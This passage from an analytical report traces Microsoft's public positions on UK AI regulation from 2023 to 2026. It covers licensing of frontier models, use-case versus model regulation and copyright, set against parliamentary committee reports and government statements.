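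Larter did not reply to Sherman and next answered a question about liability, but a few minutes later he used the same kind of argument on copyright. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that if the law made training data too hard to obtain, only "very, very large companies" would be able to train models, but he did not explain why a licence would not have the same effect.

The closest thing to a reply is in the global blueprint, which Microsoft published six months before the hearing. Microsoft wrote that licensing should apply only to the small number of models at the frontier. It added that a licensed data centre would not have to belong to a giant cloud company like Microsoft, and that developers could choose between several suppliers or build their own data centres.

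This resolves the problem for most small companies, which have no plans to train a frontier model. It does less for a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Microsoft did not make the better defence, which is that training a frontier model is already so expensive that a licence might not add much to the cost. That would depend on the licence conditions and on how fast the regulator worked.

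The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, has a section on regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee called the risk "real and growing" and warned that a few companies could quickly gain control of the market. The committee also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and wanted more attention to opportunities and more immediate risks. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* quoted a warning that established companies could gain influence while regulators were "scrabbling to keep up".

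The committee was addressing what happens when regulators depend on a few large firms to understand a technology, and that can happen even if the firms are sincere. Microsoft had offered to share its specialised knowledge to help governments decide which models should need a licence. None of this proves that Microsoft proposed licensing to keep out competitors.

The government's reply to the report did not satisfy the committee. Stowell wrote to Michelle Donelan to complain that the government was doing too little to protect competition and guard against capture in key public bodies, Computer Weekly reported. Lord Kamall, who had questioned Larter and Sherman, returned to the subject in a November 2024 debate, warning that big companies may lobby for rules that benefit them at the expense of others (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital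 Committee Report)*, 2024).

### The government's response and Milward's comment

The government replied to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report. It kept the pro-innovation approach and asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The government said in its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, that it would "not rush to legislate", because rules made quickly might soon be out of date. Smith wrote in the UK blueprint, launched the same month, that governments needed to move faster.

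But ministers had moved some way towards Microsoft's position by setting out, for the first time, their thinking on binding requirements for the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose AI. These would make developers accountable for the safety of their systems, in addition to whatever sector regulators did about particular uses. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *What is in store for UK AI*, quoted the government's view that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once people understood the risks better, and noted that nobody knew when that would be.

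The government and Microsoft now agreed that use-case regulation might not be enough for frontier models, but they differed over the remedy. In the press release, ministers wrote of possible requirements, not licences, so a developer might have had to meet safety duties without first getting permission to train or release a model. This was closer to what Sherman had asked for.

On the same day, ministers told Parliament in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the UK's approach. Microsoft did support it, but the statement did not mention that the company also wanted licensing.

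The UK government's press release quoted Milward on behalf of Microsoft and gave his title as vice-president for external affairs. He welcomed the response and said the UK would need "responsible and flexible regulation" to make the most of AI. He did not mention the possible duties on developers, although others quoted in the release did. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was particularly pleased that ministers had recognised a gap in how the most powerful systems are developed and released. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the recognition that new legislation would be needed.

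Milward appears to have made no public statement in 2023 or 2024 on licensing, AISI or the Bletchley summit. The case for licensing came from Smith, Larter and Microsoft's policy papers, and Milward's call for flexible regulation is too general to show whether he agreed.

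## Labour's delayed bill and Milward's evidence in 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The Conservatives had only set out their thinking on such regulation. By December 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill to keep Labour's promise.

### From the manifesto to the 2026 King's Speech

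A King's Speech lists the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but BusinessCloud noted that it did not introduce a bill. Press reports had led people to expect one. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggested that the new government had perhaps not had time to work out the detail.

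AISI had received safety information from some developers, but UKTN (2024) pointed out that no law required companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft to provide it. Labour also doubted that sector regulators could oversee AI. Darren Jones, the new chief secretary to the Treasury, had told UKTN that they "don't have the capacity" to do so.

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By the middle of 2025 ministers had delayed the bill to prepare a broader one that also covered copyright. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a draft could still appear by April or May 2026 if the government began consulting in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*.

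No draft of the delayed bill appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026 instead included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let government departments revise or repeal rules they considered outdated or burdensome. Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, described it as a response to complaints that regulators were adapting too slowly to innovation. On that description, the bill would change how sector regulators work and impose no new duties on model developers.

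Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had been trying to fill the gap with his own AI bill. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. The bill would create an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. In Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, he complained that Labour had changed its approach and sided "with the US and Big Tech".

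Lord Chris Holmes argued for immediate action in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026), a one-page briefing for Parliament from February. He wrote that UK governments had decided against a general AI law for a decade, leaving everyone, including innovators and investors, without clarity or consistency. Ministers wanted AI to drive growth and had responded to all 50 recommendations of their AI Opportunities Action Plan, but had produced neither a draft law nor a consultation.

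This is partly a business argument, and it answers the usual objection that regulation deters investors. But it depends on the bill being clear, since a vague law would leave companies as unsure as they are now.

Others pointed to the harm to individuals. In October 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from a panel that included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The committee heard that a "deregulatory" approach would not address harms that AI can repeat on a very large scale, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

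### Milward praises the pause

Milward gave MPs the opposite view on 10 February 2026, the same month as Holmes's briefing. The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), comes from an inquiry into trade, so the MPs' questions about AI regulation were mostly about whether it might attract or deter American investment.

Sarah Edwards, a Labour MP, asked whether any change to the system of sector regulators would make the UK more favourable for Microsoft (Q334). Milward said "pausing a little" had served the country extremely well, and that nearby jurisdictions regretted going so fast. When Edwards asked if he meant Europe, he said yes, and warned of a bureaucratic approach that slows companies down (Q335).

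As in 2023, he did not name any provision he objected to. He could have pointed out that EU lawmakers had to postpone their rules for high-risk uses, which suggests they had set deadlines that companies and standards bodies could not meet. The postponement is decent evidence for waiting, but it does not show how long to wait.

Liam Byrne, who was chairing, suggested that the UK's approach was designed to be as compatible as possible with the US approach (Q337). Milward corrected him and said it sat between the American and European approaches. He thought the EU was too focused on "the wrong kinds of transparency" and the US approach was perhaps a little light. He said some regulation was necessary because people had to trust AI before they would use it (Q338).

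Milward also supported AISI's work. The UK and US had signed a technology agreement in 2025, and he said it was attractive partly because it could align the two countries on AI security (Q312). The agreement had been suspended by the time of the hearing. Milward said Microsoft would invest anyway, but he gave AISI's work as an example of what the two governments should keep discussing (Q327). A company that sells the same products in both countries has an obvious reason to want one set of tests. AISI is also easy for a company to support because it cannot stop a release.

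### What he meant by model regulation

Milward told Edwards that the UK had been sensible to seek "a balance between model and use case regulation" (Q335). In 2023 he had told MPs to regulate the use of AI and not the AI itself, so his position may have changed, depending on what he now meant by regulating a model.

He meant that a company buying a model should be able to find out its "capabilities and dependencies" and what its developer had optimised it for, in a consistent and easy-to-use form. Developers already publish this kind of information in model cards, but a rule could make the cards standard and complete.

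Such a rule would help the bank whose lending tool runs on a model it cannot inspect. If the developer had to state what the model was built for and what it relied on, the bank could decide whether the model was suitable for lending, and a regulator could ask for an explanation if the bank ignored a warning.

But Milward's version is much narrower than the licensing Microsoft proposed in 2023, under which a regulator would decide whether a developer may release a model. Under his version, the customer decides whether to buy it. Information about a model protects its buyers but does little for the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, who are usually not its customers. A list of the model's capabilities might also help an attacker.

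It is also close to something the EU already requires. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. When he criticised European transparency, Milward may have had other disclosures in mind, such as the public summary of training data that the Act also requires, but he did not say.

The balance Milward praised existed mostly in theory, since the UK had no general law requiring developers to test their models or disclose anything about them. In the same answer, he recommended getting away from "regulating the service itself" and focusing on the use case, again using facial recognition as his example.

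Microsoft's place in the market may partly explain this. In April Milward described the company to the same committee as "primarily an orchestration layer rather than a model developer", with around 10,000 AI services available to its customers. A company that mostly supplies other people's models would benefit from better information about them, and developers such as OpenAI would provide most of it. But Microsoft also makes some models itself, so it would still be partly subject to the duty.

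### The draft AI bill

Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft had drafted its own AI bill, which set out what the company considered a sensible way to regulate. He was answering Antonia Bance, a Labour MP, who feared the US might demand changes to the digital services tax or the Online Safety Act in trade talks and asked whether he would support them (Q321). Milward said he was not aware of such conversations involving Microsoft, and that the company had long argued for stronger regulation.

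Microsoft does not appear to have published the draft. Milward did not say when the company wrote it, whether ministers had seen it, or what the sections covered. Bance did not question him on these points, and instead asked whether Microsoft shared the US administration's dislike of foreign regulation. Milward said it did not (Q322).

The public document closest to the draft is Microsoft's 2024 UK blueprint, which supported licensing. The draft may not repeat that support. Two years had passed, and Milward did not mention licences when he described model regulation to MPs.

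Praising a pause is consistent with drafting a bill, because a government that waits can write a better law, and a company that expects a law has good reason to prepare its own version early. Milward also told Edwards that Microsoft had encouraged ministers to stick with their principles and "to regulate rather than not to" (Q336). On this reading, he wanted the government to legislate, but carefully.

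Milward understood that ministers did not want to focus on a single bill and would look at regulation across several sectors, and he said that the UK was going in the right direction if it continued like this (Q335). Microsoft had drafted an AI bill and had urged governments in its own blueprint to move faster, so it might have been expected to object, or at least to say which parts of its draft could not wait.

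Each answer also suited its question. Bance asked whether Microsoft would help to weaken British law, and the draft bill showed that it would not. Edwards asked what would make the UK more attractive to Microsoft, so the pause was the better thing to mention. Both statements can be true, but MPs can learn very little about Microsoft's position from the draft until they can read it, and the company could settle the matter by publishing it.

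### Badanes and the letter of 16 March

Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, appeared before the human rights committee on 25 February, two weeks after Milward's hearing. Rob Sherman of Meta, who had argued against licensing in 2023, gave evidence beside her.

Badanes agreed with Milward on the main points. She said the UK had made "a sensible start" and was right to distinguish between models and use cases (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript, Q89). Like him, she thought that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that regulation could help.

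Badanes was clearer than Milward about who should be held responsible for a failure. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked who was responsible if a model gave someone bad legal advice or encouraged a suicidal person (Q94). Badanes said accountability should go with "meaningful control", so it would depend on whether the mistake arose in the model, in the way a company deployed it, on a platform or with a malicious user. A law based on this principle would have to cover developers as well as the businesses that use their models.

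Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked how Microsoft could control bias in Copilot, its AI assistant, when other companies' models power it (Q92). Badanes said Microsoft had more control over its own smaller models, and put the others through similar checks at deployment rather than during training. So even Microsoft, which is far better equipped than a bank, has to take a supplier's training largely on trust.

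At the end of the session Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, asked each witness for two recommendations (Q98). Badanes first asked for "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems". A duty that depends on capability applies whatever the customer does with the system, so her request is closer to Microsoft's earlier policy papers than to what Milward said about information for customers. But she did not say what the obligations should be or ask for licensing.

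Badanes's second request was for content provenance, which means attaching a record of origin to an image, video or recording. She admitted that people can remove such a record or tamper with a watermark, and recommended using several methods together (Q90). Microsoft had already asked for provenance tools and stronger laws in *Protecting Against Abusive AI Content UK*. A requirement to build provenance into AI products would regulate their design, so her most practical request was not for use-case regulation.

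Badanes and Milward also had different complaints about foreign rules. Milward thought the EU was too bureaucratic. Badanes worried that countries were all writing different rules, and did not criticise the EU's approach. She said this was complicated for technology companies but "we are big companies; we will figure it out". She was concerned that a patchwork might fail to deal with the actual risks (Q94).

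She wanted countries to agree on a common base, such as the code for AI developers that the G7 drew up through its Hiroshima process, and suggested learning from nuclear controls and civil aviation (Q97). Aviation is a demanding example because regulators certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

Microsoft wrote to the committee on 16 March. Badanes had offered to send what the company had learned from checking ages on Xbox (Q95), but the catalogue entry for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Correspondence from Microsoft on AI, 16 March 2026* (2026) describes the letter only as correspondence on AI. The title does not show whether the letter dealt with age checks or with regulation more widely.

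### Electricity and copyright

Milward returned to the Business and Trade Committee on 14 April for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. Edwards, chairing this time, said OpenAI had recently shelved its Stargate UK project, "citing energy costs and the regulation around AI" (Q23). Nobody in the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026), explains which regulation OpenAI meant, and Milward does not comment on the decision.

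Milward instead said the main constraint on what the UK could build was the supply of electricity, even more than its price (Q44). Microsoft was planning data centre capacity in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033, even if it built it within 18 months (Q24). Another project, on which it had already spent £2.5 billion to £3 billion, would have to be ready to shut down at 20 minutes' notice for the next year and a half, because the local substation had not been upgraded (Q52).

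If Milward is right, lighter AI rules would do little to bring large data centres to Britain. Matthew Evans of techUK told the MPs that business leaders in its latest poll had ranked regulatory costs and tax above energy for the first time. But they were talking about the whole technology sector and all kinds of regulation. Neither witness gave the committee much reason to think that a law on frontier models would decide where companies built data centres.

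The only legal restriction Milward raised was on text and data mining, in which software copies and analyses large amounts of material. UK copyright law limits this for commercial purposes. Clinton Hasell of the data centre company Kao Data said the law discouraged companies from training large models in Britain, but did not affect those running models already trained elsewhere (Q31). Milward took "a slightly different view". He said restrictions also affected companies that wanted to adapt or use a model, because computers had to be able to read the data.

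His claim is well supported for adapting a model, which usually means training it further on new material. It is less clear for running one, because that depends on whether the system copies protected work to answer. Milward did not say how he would change the law. Evans said that techUK had been comfortable with letting developers mine material unless its owner opted out, but that ministers had ruled this out (Q38).

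This suggests that relying on existing law does not always mean lighter regulation. Copyright law long predates generative AI and applies to any technology, and it was the only law that Milward identified in April as an obstacle.

### Two committees ask for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Its conclusions were much tougher than anything Badanes had asked for. The report calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee found that powerful developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, though those businesses often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

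This is the strongest argument against relying on use-case regulation alone. The committee thought that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it. That is nearly the same as Badanes's principle of meaningful control, but the committee took it to mean that Parliament should legislate.

That month Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who now chairs the committee, introduced a private member's bill to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence". The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill and made its draft public. Bills like this rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

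Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days later, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. He recalled that the early laws against child labour achieved little until the state created factory inspectors in 1833. This is a good argument for funding AISI, though the inspectors also had a law to enforce.

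In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to the committee that had questioned Milward, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Byrne was still chair, and Edwards and Bance were still members. The committee agreed with Milward that the UK should spread AI through the economy and that this depended on trust, but it did not think the pause had produced that trust.

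The MPs noted that frontier AI can serve many purposes and does not just perform one task, which makes it hard to regulate by use. They found ten gaps in the UK's framework, including:

- no legal power for the state to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The customer information Milward had described would not fill any of these four gaps. The committee's recommendations included targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It also warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would get access to a model before release, or that any action would follow if AISI and the company disagreed about the model's safety.

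### The position in December 2026

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed some of this on 30 November. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification and AI for good. He wanted incidents to be reported quickly and suggested that outside experts might work inside AI companies.

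He offered these as the start of an international conversation, which Britain would lead when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out acting alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he had rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026) reported that Reynolds told the BBC a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it cut off Britain's access to frontier models. He said the US developed the most advanced models first and China followed after a delay, so no single country could deal with the problem by passing a law.

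Labour knew where the models came from when it made its promise in 2024. But the risk Reynolds described is real, because a developer that dislikes British rules can release its model elsewhere first. Milward had told MPs in February that the UK's approach had not harmed trade with the US so far, though there had been very little regulation to test this.

Reynolds's objection is most persuasive against a power to block a release. It is weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, or to tell customers what a model can do and what it depends on. Few developers would give up the British market to avoid such duties, and Milward had already told MPs that informing customers was "very sensible".
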